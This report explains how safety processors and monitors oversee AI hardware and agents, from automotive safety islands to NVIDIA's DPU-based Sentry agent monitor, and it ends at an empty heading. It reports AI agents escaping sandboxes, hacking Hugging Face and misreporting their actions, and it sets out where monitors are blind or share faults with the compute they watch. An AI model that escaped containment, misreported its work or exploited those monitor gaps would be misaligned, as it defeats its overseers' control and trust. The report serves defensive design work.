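# Independent on-chip safety processors for AI compute: how they work and what separation protects against

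## What a safety processor is and what it can be separated from

A safety processor is a small computer that monitors a larger one and can restrict or stop it. Carmakers put safety processors beside the powerful chips that steer partly automated vehicles, and chip companies now sell related devices for the data-centre machines that train and run AI models. The case for using one rests on its independence, because it should keep working and act when a fault, a bug or an attack disables the larger computer. Whether it does depends on what the two computers share, which can range from a single processor core to just a network link and a written specification.

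### What runs where in an AI server

The DGX B300 is a typical server for training and running AI models. According to NVIDIA, its maker, it holds eight GPUs. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common kind of accelerator, a chip built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Two Intel Xeon chips act as host processors, which run the operating system, start programs and send work to the GPUs. The accelerators and host processors together form the main compute, the part that a safety processor would monitor.

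Eight network cards link the GPUs to those in other servers. Two other network chips, called data processing units or DPUs, carry storage and management traffic. NVIDIA defines a DPU as a chip that combines a fast network interface with its own programmable processor cores. It can therefore run services that would otherwise run on the host, which makes it a natural place for inspection software.

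The server also contains a baseboard management controller, a small computer on a replaceable module with its own network port. An administrator can use it to read voltages, temperatures, fan speeds and basic information about each GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Using the Baseboard Management Controller (BMC)*. The server needs at least three of its twelve power supplies to start, and with fewer, only this controller runs. Its purpose is maintenance, but it is the nearest thing to a safety processor that ordinary servers already have.

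Nearly all these parts run firmware, the low-level software that a chip needs to start and manage itself. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* covers firmware for the host processors, the GPUs, the switches between GPUs and the management controller. An administrator can install updates from the host or out-of-band, which means through a path that doesn't depend on the host's operating system. Either way, the packages come from a single NVIDIA support portal.

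The GPU itself contains a small management processor. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains that this GPU System Processor takes over start-up and management tasks that the driver, the software through which the host controls the GPU, used to perform on the host. Its firmware comes with the driver. A note from NVIDIA quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* describes the driver as split between the two processors. Putting a second processor inside an accelerator is therefore not new, but one faulty driver release could introduce mistakes into both halves of the driver, however well the hardware separates them.

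### Observe, decide, act

A safety processor in such a machine collects measurements, compares them with a rule, and intervenes when the rule requires it. The simplest version is a watchdog, a timer that the main compute must keep resetting. If a reset doesn't arrive in time, the watchdog restarts or halts the machine. A basic watchdog can detect whether something is still sending resets, but not whether the computation is correct.

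*Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (Abella, Cazorla and colleagues, 2023) sets out a much fuller design for high-performance chips in cars and aircraft. Even observing the chip involves a hard tradeoff between detail and storage. A monitor can trace every transaction between two components, such as a cache and main memory, but this takes enormous storage. It can instead count the data transferred over a period, which takes only a few counters but loses most of the detail.

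The decision step can raise a false alarm or give no signal when there is a real failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which defines much of the vocabulary used here, distinguishes these two errors. Tightening the rule to catch more real failures will often produce more false alarms, and an operator who has lost a week of training to them has a reason to switch the monitor off.

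In the design by Abella and colleagues, the safety processor can limit a program's use of shared resources in advance, stall an offending process for a while, reset a component or switch the system to a degraded mode. The last resort is a safe state, in which the system can do no harm even if it also does no work. For a partly automated car, this might mean returning control to the driver or stopping somewhere safe. The response must come within what automotive engineers call the fault-tolerant time interval, the longest time a fault can go uncontrolled before a hazard becomes possible.

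For an AI server, the obvious safe states are power off and no network access, but they are safe only if nothing essential depends on the model. An aircraft cannot safely be switched off in mid-flight, so it must keep working through a fault. Engineers call such systems fail-operational.

### Faults and common causes

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is a wrong internal state, and a failure occurs when that wrong state reaches the service the system delivers. For example, a particle of radiation striking a memory cell is a fault, the flipped bit is an error, and a wrong answer sent to a user is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, since the program may overwrite the flipped bit before using it.

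That radiation strike is also a random fault, meaning a physical fault that hits one part by chance. An identical chip in the next slot keeps working, so a second copy helps most against this kind of fault.

A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or software that is present in every copy. If a chip's multiplier gives the wrong product for one rare pair of numbers, every chip of that model does the same, so comparing two of them won't reveal the error. Manufacturers publish lists of such mistakes, called errata, and typically keep finding new ones for as long as a processor is in use. Mistakes in the specification are even harder to catch, because a part can pass every test against its specification and still do the wrong thing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the main safety standard for car electronics, is meant to reduce two risks, systematic failures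 and random hardware failures.

Malicious interference is a deliberate attempt to alter or halt a system or to obtain its secrets. In one example from the 2004 taxonomy, an attacker heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer until it makes errors that defeat the software's protections. Attacks usually depend on an existing weakness, often an ordinary design mistake, so a systematic fault can cause harm by accident and also when an attacker finds it. The interference may also come from the workload itself. NVIDIA (2026) cites reports from several AI laboratories of agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools) breaking out of the environments meant to contain them. A safety processor has to withstand the same actions whether or not "malicious" is the right word for an AI agent.

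Another type of failure is common-cause failure, in which two or more parts fail from the same cause. Suppose one voltage regulator feeds both an accelerator and its safety processor, and the voltage dips for an instant. The accelerator continues with corrupted data while the safety processor hangs, so nothing intervenes. A complete power cut would be less dangerous because the accelerator would stop too. The dip is the cause, and the regulator is the coupling factor, which is the shared element that lets one cause reach both parts.

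The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses four criteria when it collects data on such events. At least two components must fail or be degraded, this must happen within a period that puts the success of the safety task in doubt, it must result from a single shared cause and coupling mechanism, and it must occur inside the defined boundaries of the components. The first criterion also covers a component with a deficiency that would have made it fail if it had been needed. This matters a great deal for safety processors, which spend most of their time waiting. A safety processor could be broken for months before the accelerator does anything that needs stopping, and the two failures can be disastrous even if they don't begin at the same time.

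Car engineers distinguish common-cause failures from cascading ones. In the definitions collected in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a cascading failure occurs when one element's failure causes another to fail, as when an overheating accelerator damages the monitor next to it. Distance and insulation can stop a cascading failure, but they can't prevent a common-cause failure that comes from a flaw both parts had when they left the factory.

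Physical closeness is only one of the things engineers look for when they assess whether parts could fail together. NRC guidance groups components as prone to common-cause failure when they are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, among other things. Reliability engineers measure this risk with the beta factor, the fraction of a part's failures that also disable its partner.

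### Degrees of separation

The available arrangements can be ordered roughly from least to most separate. The order is rough because it combines distance with difference of origin, and a designer can have one without the other.

The least separated form of safety processor is a protected mode on the same core. Arm's TrustZone works this way, and Abella and colleagues class it as a highly coupled island for security. The core alternates between ordinary and protected software, and the hardware keeps ordinary software out of the protected software's memory. The monitor still shares the core, clock, power supply and design with the software it monitors, so a broken arithmetic unit gives wrong answers to both.

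A separate core on the same die, or piece of silicon, gives the monitor its own circuits. If the core also has its own memory, clock and power supply, it is a safety island in the strict sense. Designers can connect it directly to the chip's internal wiring, so it can monitor activity in detail and respond almost immediately. The drawback is that the island is designed for one chip and must be reworked for the next. The island and the main processor also still share the silicon and the heat that spreads through it, the package, the external power source and the manufacturing run, and usually the design team and its tools.

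The monitor can be a chiplet, a small separate die mounted beside the main one in the same package. A crack or manufacturing defect in one die leaves the other intact, and a company can reuse the same monitor with many different processors. But in the chiplet design that Abella and colleagues describe, the monitor may be unable to reach some internal connections and takes longer to read the rest, which can rule out measures that must act at once. As a partial remedy, they suggest sending test traffic towards a part the monitor can't observe and inferring from the reply time how busy that part is. The two dies still share the package, its cooling and its power feed, and in most cases they come from the same vendor.

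Moving the monitor to a separate chip on the board means it no longer shares a package with the main compute. The management controller and the DPUs in the DGX B300 are separated from the GPUs in this way. They still share the server's power supplies, cooling and source of firmware with the main compute, and the DPUs and GPUs come from the same company. The DPUs' position also limits what they can inspect, because they serve the storage and management networks, while traffic between GPUs in different machines goes through the other eight network cards. A monitor on those DPUs would therefore be much better placed to examine a file transfer than a training run.

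Using a safety chip from another vendor removes the shared design team and many shared design habits. NVIDIA's DRIVE AGX Orin, a computer for automated cars, includes a safety microcontroller made by Infineon, and Intel's Go platform used one from the same family. The two chips still share a board, power and surroundings, and whoever combines them writes one set of requirements for both. The two companies may also license the same processor designs or use the same factories. Abella and colleagues expect some loss of efficiency, because a microcontroller designed to work alone lacks hardware for tasks such as tracking how the main chip's cores interfere with one another.

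At the greatest degree of separation, the safety device is at another site. Hall reports in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested one version, in which each data-centre chip would stop unless it received a message from "the authorities" every minute. Fire, flood and power loss in the data centre can't affect the sender. But the sender and the chip still share a network path, a message format and cryptographic keys or code for checking the message. A bigger problem is that some circuit next to the accelerator has to receive the message and stop the chip. That circuit has one of the lesser degrees of separation, and shares with the accelerator whatever any safety processor at that degree would share.

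People use "on-chip" and similar terms loosely for several of these arrangements. NVIDIA's September 2026 post introducing its Open Agent Safety Platform has "in-silicon agent monitoring" in the title, but the monitor runs on a BlueField-4 DPU, a separate chip from the processor that runs the agents. "In-silicon" could describe a monitor on either chip. Abella and colleagues similarly allow "safety island" to cover a standalone microcontroller. A claim about an "on-chip" safeguard is therefore hard to assess without knowing which die the safeguard is on and who made it.

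### Three different things to watch

Safety processors also differ in what they monitor. Some check the health of the hardware. The safety island on Intel's Atom x6000FE chips monitors faults and temperature, provides watchdog timers and runs diagnostics on itself. Others monitor the behaviour of an AI workload. NVIDIA Sentry does this from a DPU so that agents on the host cannot alter it (NVIDIA, 2026). A third kind checks whether a chip has permission to run. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that would work only with a valid "operating license".

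These jobs are easy to confuse but have little to do with one another. A stolen accelerator can be working perfectly, and a licensed one can run an agent that is breaking into somebody's network while every temperature is normal and every calculation is correct. The jobs also have different requirements. Health checks benefit from being close to the hardware, because the useful signals are inside the chip. A workload monitor needs to be on the path that the agent's messages take. For a licence check, tamper resistance matters more than a quick response, because the likely adversary is the chip's owner, who has physical possession of it and plenty of time.

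### Why the subject is current

In September 2025 Richard Ho, head of hardware at OpenAI, told an industry conference that AI safety "has to be built into the hardware". According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, he complained that most safety work is in software and assumes secure hardware and an operator who can shut the models down. He called the models "really devious". His proposals included kill switches in the system that coordinates a cluster, circuits that detect unusual patterns of computation and memory use, and secure enclaves (protected areas) in both host processors and accelerators. These proposals cover several degrees of separation, from a mode within a processor to equipment serving a whole cluster.

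On July 23, 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on shutting down AI models. Their announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain a "technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. It would apply to systems that used more than $100 million of computing in training and brought in at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and companies that defied the order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill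 also reflects the safe-state problem, since the Secretary would have to consider whether the required measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill does not require a safety processor or any other hardware, so a company could apparently comply with a switch made entirely of software on the main compute. This is so even though the drafters plainly had interference in mind, since the bill's list of serious incidents includes a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor. The test exemption is odd too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed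 before the end of the congressional session.

A safety processor has to notice that something is wrong and act in time, on a machine whose faults it may share. That is harder than cutting the power to one server, where "you literally unplug a cable," as Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall. How separate the processor is from the rest of the machine determines which causes of failure are removed.

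## Safety processors that check AI chips for hardware faults

Chip vendors publish fairly detailed accounts of the safety processors in cars and robots. These processors check for hardware faults such as flipped bits, drifting voltages and unresponsive cores. Much of their layout comes from the electronic throttle, an older and simpler machine.

### Three levels of checking in engine control

In a car with an electronic throttle, a computer reads the accelerator pedal's position and opens the throttle, so a fault in the computer could make the car surge forward. German carmakers developed the E-Gas monitoring concept to prevent this. *Efficient Application of Multi-Core Processors Within the 3-Level Monitoring Concept* (Großmann, Hirz and Fabian, 2016) dates the concept's three levels of checking to the 1990s and reports that other automotive systems now follow the same requirements.

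dSPACE, which sells computers for developing and testing vehicle software, offers a version of the scheme. The first level carries out the function, which for a throttle means calculating how far to open it. The second level checks the function, for example by testing whether the input signals are plausible. In an engine it might also calculate the most torque that the pedal position could justify, and cut the engine back if the real torque is higher. The third level checks the computer that runs the other two.

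The function and its monitor usually run on the same processor, so a broken multiplier could corrupt both. The third level guards against this with a separate chip that sends the processor a series of numbers to feed into a test calculation. The processor has to return each correct answer within a set time window. After too many wrong or badly timed answers, the chip cuts power to the throttle motor.

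Engineers call this a question-and-answer watchdog. It is stricter than a plain timer. A program stuck in a loop can keep resetting a plain timer if the loop contains the reset instruction, but it is unlikely to answer changing questions correctly. The watchdog can still miss a fault in circuits that the test calculation doesn't use, or a brief fault that has passed before the next question. It also can't detect a mistake in the throttle program, because the processor would answer every question correctly and then calculate the wrong throttle opening.

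Some of the E-Gas rules apply to almost any safety processor. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), an engineer's notes on the standard, monitoring of the controller must be "robust and simple", possibly with a dedicated chip. The notes also explain that the function and its monitor are developed independently so that a systematic error doesn't affect both in the same way. The engineering blogger nvdungx quotes another rule, which is to test the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle. Without such tests, a broken shut-off path, like a broken safety processor, can go unnoticed until it is needed.

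### NVIDIA Thor's island and its external microcontroller

Thor is a chip that combines general-purpose Arm processor cores, a GPU and several smaller accelerators. NVIDIA sells it for cars as DRIVE AGX Thor and for robots and industrial machines as IGX Thor. Agility's humanoid warehouse robot Digit uses the IGX line, according to NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety*.

Thor includes a safety island, which NVIDIA calls the Functional Safety Island and describes as an independent, redundant set of processors with onboard memory and its own power rail and clocks. The most detailed public description, NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)*, covers the version in Orin, Thor's predecessor. Orin's island has eight Arm Cortex-R52 cores working as four pairs. Each pair has private memory, and the pairs share another three megabytes. The island takes its clock signal from its own crystal, and firewalls block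 access from the rest of the chip.

The Orin island has no permanent storage. At start-up, the main chip's bootloader copies firmware into the island's memory, so the island cannot respond if the main chip fails before then. Thor's island also exchanges data with the main processor cores through a reserved part of the main memory, according to NVIDIA's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*. The safety island is only partly independent of the main chip, and depends on it most during start-up.

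A second monitor covers part of this gap. It is a safety microcontroller, a small self-contained computer, on the carrier board that the Thor module plugs into. In the car version it is an Infineon AURIX TC397, though NVIDIA has redesigned its software to support several vendors' chips. On the older IGX Orin, the microcontroller is always on and directly controls the main chip's power and the power supply's enable pins, according to NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*. It can therefore shut the main chip down without relying on the main chip.

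The safety microcontroller itself depends on other components. NVIDIA's *Software Safety Components* lists a board management controller, running Linux, that can reset the IGX Orin's safety microcontroller and replace its firmware. Anyone who took over the management controller might be able to disable the microcontroller's monitoring, unless the microcontroller rejects unauthorised firmware. The microcontroller also depends on a power regulator, which NVIDIA advises customers not to test because the microcontroller can't be trusted to work if the regulator malfunctions. NVIDIA relies instead on the regulator's certification to the highest automotive safety level.

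Those levels, called ASILs, run from A to D, with D the strictest. NVIDIA developed the IGX chip under a process that meets level D for avoiding systematic faults, but the chip as a whole meets only level B for random hardware faults. On the parallel industrial scale, NVIDIA rates the island one level above the rest of the chip. In all these designs, the vendor heavily protects a small region and uses it to check the rest, because duplicating a whole GPU would be very expensive.

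### One memory fault, step by step

Suppose radiation flips a bit in one of a neural network's weights, the learned numbers that the GPU multiplies by its inputs. Thor's GPU uses the machine's main memory, so the weight is stored there. According to NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, Thor stores 2 bytes of error-correcting code for every 32 bytes of data. The memory controller calculates the code when it writes the data and checks it when it reads the data back. It repairs a single flipped bit immediately, so the GPU receives the correct weight, and the island logs the event.

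Two flipped bits in the same block are more serious because the code can detect them but not repair them. To make this less likely, the island can continuously read through the memory and repair single flips before a second one occurs in the same block.

If it happens anyway, an error signal goes to the Hardware Safety Manager, a circuit that collects such signals from across the chip and interrupts the island's processors. This step doesn't involve the main operating system, so it works even if that system has crashed. According to NVIDIA's *Error Reporting*, a program on the island then reads the hardware's registers to find where the error came from and passes a report to another program, the system error handler, which determines how serious the error is.

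NVIDIA supplies only a placeholder error handler, which treats certain errors as critical for demonstration purposes. The carmaker or its supplier has to write the real one, including the rule for which faults should stop the car. The quality of the island's hardware therefore doesn't indicate how good that rule is.

For a critical fault, the island sends a failure report to the microcontroller over a serial link and signals on a dedicated error pin. The microcontroller then starts a failover, in which a backup takes over or the machine enters a safe state. In NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps*, the microcontroller checks the pin every millisecond and exchanges packets with the island every 10 milliseconds, in which time a car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 30 centimetres.

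During normal operation, the pin keeps switching between high and low, and the microcontroller treats a pin stuck at either value as a failure. A dead island therefore can't keep signalling that everything is fine. The microcontroller also reports damaged packets. Under NVIDIA's instructions, that error is a sign that the island itself is faulty, and a failover must begin.

A timer should limit how long the island's own software can take. NVIDIA's release notes for Thor mention a "WGD" timer, presumably a watchdog. Its maximum is 255 milliseconds, compared with 512 on Orin. The same car would travel nearly eight metres in 255 milliseconds. The fault-tolerant time interval has to cover the whole chain, including the time the brakes need, so a carmaker would probably set the timer well below its maximum.

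After an uncorrectable memory error, the island also resets the main system. When the system restarts, the bootloader stops using the damaged page of memory and adds it to a list of retired pages, which it keeps in two copies. The island stops sending packets during a hard reset, but the microcontroller continues to monitor the pin. A car that must keep driving during the reset needs another computer to drive it.

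This sequence also depends on the software release. NVIDIA's *Open Items* (2025) lists handling of these memory errors as unsupported in DriveOS 7.0.3, a version of the car software that NVIDIA documented in July 2025. In that version, the hardware could detect the fault, but the steps that should follow were missing.

Errors that software discovers reach the safety island less reliably, because a program on the main processor has to report them through a software library and a driver. A crashed program may report nothing, and a compromised one could stay silent or send false alarms. NVIDIA's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting*, written for Orin, warns that the error queue for some storage devices holds only one entry, so a critical error can get lost while the system is reporting a minor one. NVIDIA suggests treating every error from those devices as the most severe kind, which will presumably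 cause more unnecessary stops.

A safety processor can sometimes pause machinery instead of stopping it immediately. NVIDIA's *Safety Features* describes how the IGX Orin's microcontroller regularly requests temperature readings from a program on the main processor. If the program stops responding, the microcontroller sends a pause command within three seconds to an attached chip that controls machinery. If the program has not recovered after three minutes, the microcontroller sends a stop command. It sends the stop command without pausing first if the safety island reports a hardware failure or someone presses the emergency button.

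Leaving a safe state requires as much care as entering one. In the sample programs that NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* describes for robots and forklifts, the safe state stays in force even after the missing signals resume. An external controller must request a release, and the program rejects the request while any fault remains active. Without these checks, an intermittent fault could repeatedly start and stop a forklift with people nearby.

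### What the checks detect and what they miss

The island checks itself using lockstep, in which two identical cores run the same program and a circuit compares their outputs. If a particle strikes one core, the outputs differ and the circuit raises an alarm. With only two cores, the circuit can't tell which is right, so the usual response is to stop or retry. With three cores, two could outvote a faulty one, but this requires a third set of hardware.

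A voltage dip is harder to catch because it reaches both cores at once and could cause the same error in each. Designers therefore delay one core slightly. Abella and colleagues explain that a disturbance then hits the two cores in different states, so any errors it causes should differ and the comparison should reveal them. Detection isn't guaranteed, and laboratory measurements of how often lockstep succeeds come later in the report. The delay doesn't help against a design flaw or software bug that both cores share, or a wrong input that both receive.

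Error-correcting memory protects data only from when the memory controller writes it until the controller reads it back. If the GPU calculates a wrong number, the controller computes a valid code for that number, so error correction doesn't catch the mistake. NVIDIA documents what happens when one or two bits in a block flip. When three or more flip, codes of this general type can process the error as a single flip and change the data to another wrong value.

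One way to check an accelerator's calculations is to send it a test pattern, an input whose correct output engineers have already worked out. If a circuit in the accelerator is permanently stuck and the pattern exercises that circuit, the output will be wrong. The test misses a temporary fault from a radiation strike if the fault begins and ends between patterns, and it may miss a flaw that affects only a few rare combinations of numbers. If engineers get the expected outputs by running an accelerator of the same design, the test will also miss design flaws, because both accelerators will make the same errors.

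The IGX Orin can also run a broader self-test of the main chip at power-on, under the microcontroller's control. NVIDIA's sample software only prints whether the chip passed, so the machine's builder has to add a rule to keep a failed chip from starting work.

Testing between jobs is less attractive if the accelerator is always busy. *Apparatus and Method for Diagnostic Coverage of a Neural Network Accelerator* (2024), a patent application, describes a way to check real work as it happens. Neural networks multiply each input by many weights. Suppose the input is 5 and the weights are 2, 3 and 4. The accelerator produces 10, 15 and 20, which add up to 45. A checker that has stored the sum of the weights, 9, can multiply it by 5 and get 45 with a single multiplication. If a fault turns the 15 into 31, the accelerator's products add up to 61 and the checker detects a mismatch. In general, for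 an input *x* and weights *w₁* to *wₙ*, the check is that

*xw₁ + xw₂ + … + xwₙ = x(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)*.

For a filter with nine weights, this takes nine additions, one multiplication and a comparison. The checker can be slower than the accelerator and still verify its multiplications. Because software can add up the weights in advance, the check can also catch a weight that later changes in memory. It misses errors that cancel out, as well as a corrupted input, which goes undetected because *x* appears on both sides. With floating-point numbers, the two sides round differently, so the checker has to tolerate small differences and will miss equally small errors. The design also allows the checker to be one of the accelerator's own arithmetic units, which leaves very little separation between the two.

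A heartbeat takes much less computation but also checks much less. In NVIDIA's robot software, a gateway sends the decision program a sequence number every two seconds, and the program must return the same number. A matching number shows that the program is running and that the reply is new. But copying a number requires almost no calculation, so the heartbeat, unlike the throttle's watchdog, is a poor test of whether the processor can still do arithmetic.

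### Arm's and Texas Instruments' islands

Arm mainly licenses processor designs to other companies. Its Zena CSS is a design for a car's main computer that includes a safety island. According to Arm's *Functional Safety Drives Next-Generation SDVs with Automotive Compute Solutions*, the island has Cortex-R82AE cores in lockstep and an always-on, isolated power and clock domain.

It also manages clocks, voltages and resets, and has a critical role in starting the system. On Orin, by contrast, the main chip's bootloader loads the island's firmware. An island that is running before the main compute can supervise the main compute's start-up or prevent it from starting. However, a broken island may also keep a working computer from starting, which is an acceptable failure for most cars.

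Arm's *Fault Management Unit (FMU)* describes a hierarchy of units that each collect fault signals from one area of the chip and pass them upwards as critical or non-critical. One unit covers the interconnect, the wiring through which parts of the chip exchange data. Another circuit, the Safety Status Unit, changes the system's operating state in response to faults. Sorting faults in hardware saves time, but chip designers must then settle part of the response in advance. NVIDIA leaves more of it to the carmaker's software.

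Texas Instruments builds an island into its Jacinto 7 vehicle processors. The company's *Safety Architectural Overview* (2022) rates the island at level D for random faults and the main part of the chip at up to level B, a division close to Thor's. The island's two Cortex-R5F cores "can be operated in lockstep", so lockstep is an option for the customer to choose. In a presentation, Texas Instruments calls the arrangement a "chip inside a chip", with separate voltages, clocks and resets. The method is to confirm that the island works correctly, then use it to check everything else.

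All three islands use Arm's core designs, as do the main processors they monitor, so a systematic fault in those designs could affect both. The external monitor in the car version of Thor, Infineon's AURIX microcontroller, uses Infineon's own core design, which adds some design diversity as well as physical separation.

Texas Instruments (2022) describes an industry shift toward moving safety functions into the main processor. In what it calls the traditional arrangement for controlling a machine such as a robot, two separate safety controllers watch the application processor, each with its own data, clock and power paths. In the next arrangement, one of the two safety functions moves onto a core inside the main processor while the other stays on a separate piece of silicon. Thor, with its safety island and external microcontroller, roughly matches this second arrangement.

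At the highest level of integration, one safety function moves into the central compute processor and the other into the communication processor, leaving no external safety controller. Texas Instruments lists less board space and lower component cost as benefits. The two functions are still on separate chips, but each now shares its chip with the kind of complex software it is supposed to guard against, and a fault that destroys the compute processor also destroys one of the two safety functions. Separate power and clock domains partly make up for this. Flexibility is the other reason given for the change, and nobody seems to be arguing that the integrated version is safer.

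### Plausible inputs and wrong conclusions

Orin's island can execute about ten billion instructions a second, while NVIDIA rates the chip's accelerators at hundreds of trillions of operations a second. If one instruction counts as one operation, the accelerators are more than ten thousand times faster, so the island can't rerun a neural network to check its answer. It can run checks that need little compute, such as checking the sum of the weights or testing whether inputs and outputs are plausible.

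NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* is an example of a plausibility check. During installation, the software records how each camera's picture normally looks, including its brightness, contrast and sharpness. It then compares the live picture with that reference to detect a fogged or blocked lens. This is useful because a network may produce nonsense from a fogged picture even when the hardware is flawless. The check doesn't show whether the network interprets a clear picture correctly.

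NVIDIA's forklift example has this weakness. Cameras watch a trailer while a forklift loads it, and a neural network detects people and vehicles crossing a line at the entrance. A separate decision program turns off one of the forklift's protective functions so that it can work inside, but only if the forklift is in the trailer, the count of people inside is zero and nobody is in the restricted area. If the network misses a person walking in, the count stays at zero, and the program correctly applies its rule but gives a dangerous command, even though the cameras are unobstructed and the hardware has no faults.

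NVIDIA allows the decision program to run on either the safety island or the main processor. NVIDIA's *Runtime Profile* measured it on the main processor, where the safety software used about 0.5% of capacity. The software also used a substantial share of a small vision accelerator, and it ran on the same Thor chip as the network it was checking. That load is small enough that there is little reason to leave the checks out. But a machine with a certified safety island can still make its most important safety decision outside the island.

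Some designs try to check the AI's conclusions directly, which applies the second level of the throttle scheme to a far harder problem. The 2025 patent *Independent safety monitoring of an automated driving system* describes a separate "companion" computer that examines the driving computer's decisions, such as what an object is or which path to take. If a decision looks unsafe, the companion can substitute another action or hand control to a backup. It also monitors its own hardware and can disable part of the driving system if it finds a fault there.

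The second level works well for a throttle because a few lines of arithmetic can calculate the maximum torque justified by a given pedal position. Driving has some comparable limits, such as the distance needed to stop behind another car. Such a limit is much harder to write for a model that produces text or code. Hardware checks can't replace it, because a chip can pass all of them while the model running on it writes malicious code.

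## Safety processors that watch and stop AI workloads in data centres

A monitor has to examine a model's requests and actions to catch it writing malicious code on a healthy chip. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform does this for AI agents in data centres. NVIDIA launched it on September 28, 2026, after several escapes by agents. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents worked together to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) dates the breach to May and June. NVIDIA says some escaped agents also misreported what they had done, so a monitor can't rely on an agent's own account.

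NVIDIA's platform acts on individual agents, while two research proposals from 2025 would control the accelerator itself. Their approach raises different problems and has drawn much stronger opposition.

### A software sandbox and a separate chip

An AI agent has two main parts, which often run on different machines. The model runs on accelerators and produces text. A program called a harness sends the model its instructions, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. In NVIDIA's design, the harness runs on Vera, the company's general-purpose server processor. The model can belong to another company. A diagram from NVIDIA (2026) shows models from nine developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

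OpenShell is the software boundary around the harness. Its sandbox restricts which files and processes the agent can use. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy and controls its access to credentials such as passwords. A gateway creates and removes sandboxes and manages their policies. A policy prover uses formal verification, a mathematical way of checking software, to confirm that a policy grants no more than the organisation's stated maximum, but it doesn't check whether that maximum is too generous.

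An agent starts with no permissions and gets only those that the policy grants. Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to its chat service Slack, where users can approve or reject an agent's requests for more permissions.

OpenShell runs on the same processor as the agent, so a flaw in the operating system might let the agent escape the sandbox and take control of the supervisor. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, cites a broadly similar flaw that the security company Wiz found in 2025 in a different NVIDIA product, the Container Toolkit. That flaw let software escape from a container, a package that isolates a program along with the files it needs.

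NVIDIA designed Sentry to keep working after such an escape. According to NVIDIA, Sentry's BlueField-4 DPU is a separate chip from both the GPU and Vera, and it connects to the host server through PCIe, the usual connection for cards inside a computer. A company can run OpenShell without Sentry. NVIDIA makes both chips and the software on them, so a mistake common to the two could weaken both layers.

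No data-centre accelerator on sale appears to have an on-die monitor of AI behaviour. The GPU System Processor in NVIDIA's GPUs is in the right place to act as one, but it handles start-up and management.

### One request through Sentry

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a company's software, and the model outputs a command for the harness to download a package from a website the agent hasn't used before. The OpenShell supervisor checks the request first. If the policy allows package downloads, the request leaves the Vera processor and reaches the DPU.

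Sentry's gateway program, DOCA Tower, then decrypts the agent's web traffic. Encryption normally hides the contents of this traffic from any device between the two ends. Tower, which NVIDIA built on an open-source proxy called Envoy, reads it by having the agent's encrypted connection end at the DPU and opening a second connection from there to the destination. For this to work, the agent's machine normally has to accept the proxy's certificate. The DPU then handles prompts, passwords and files in readable form, which makes it a valuable target for attackers.

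Tower next evaluates the request against rules written for Open Policy Agent, an open-source rule engine. The rules can cover both what the request contains and what is running on the host. For example, a rule might allow a download only if the agent's container has an approved hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes. NVIDIA says rules can also refer to an approved list of software components.

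Rules like these can block a forbidden address, but they may miss a malicious package on a permitted website. Sentry can therefore also use AI classifiers, which sort text into categories such as normal and suspicious, to detect when an agent's behaviour drifts. An inline classifier holds up each request until the check is finished. An out-of-band classifier avoids this delay by examining the traffic separately, but a malicious package may already be on the machine by the time the classifier raises an alarm.

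Meanwhile, another program on the DPU, DOCA Argus, inspects the host's memory through direct memory access, which lets a device read a computer's memory without involving its processor. Raw memory is a long series of numbers, so Argus first identifies the host's Linux version, then uses a map of that version to find the records of processes and threads. NVIDIA says Argus compares running programs' hashes with the expected ones and checks the commands that started them. If the downloaded package opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone elsewhere type commands on the machine, Argus should detect a process that doesn't fit the agent's normal profile.

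If nothing looks wrong, the request continues to the website. Otherwise, Sentry can quarantine the agent. The DPU sits on the node's only path to the model, so closing that path cuts the harness off from the model that directs it. Programs the harness has already started might keep running until something else stops them, but without network access they could do much less harm outside the machine.

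Sentry also keeps a tamper-evident record of agents' requests on the DPU, so any later changes to the record can be detected. Investigators can compare this record with an agent's own account of its work, which would have helped with the agents that misreported their escapes.

### What Sentry can and can't observe

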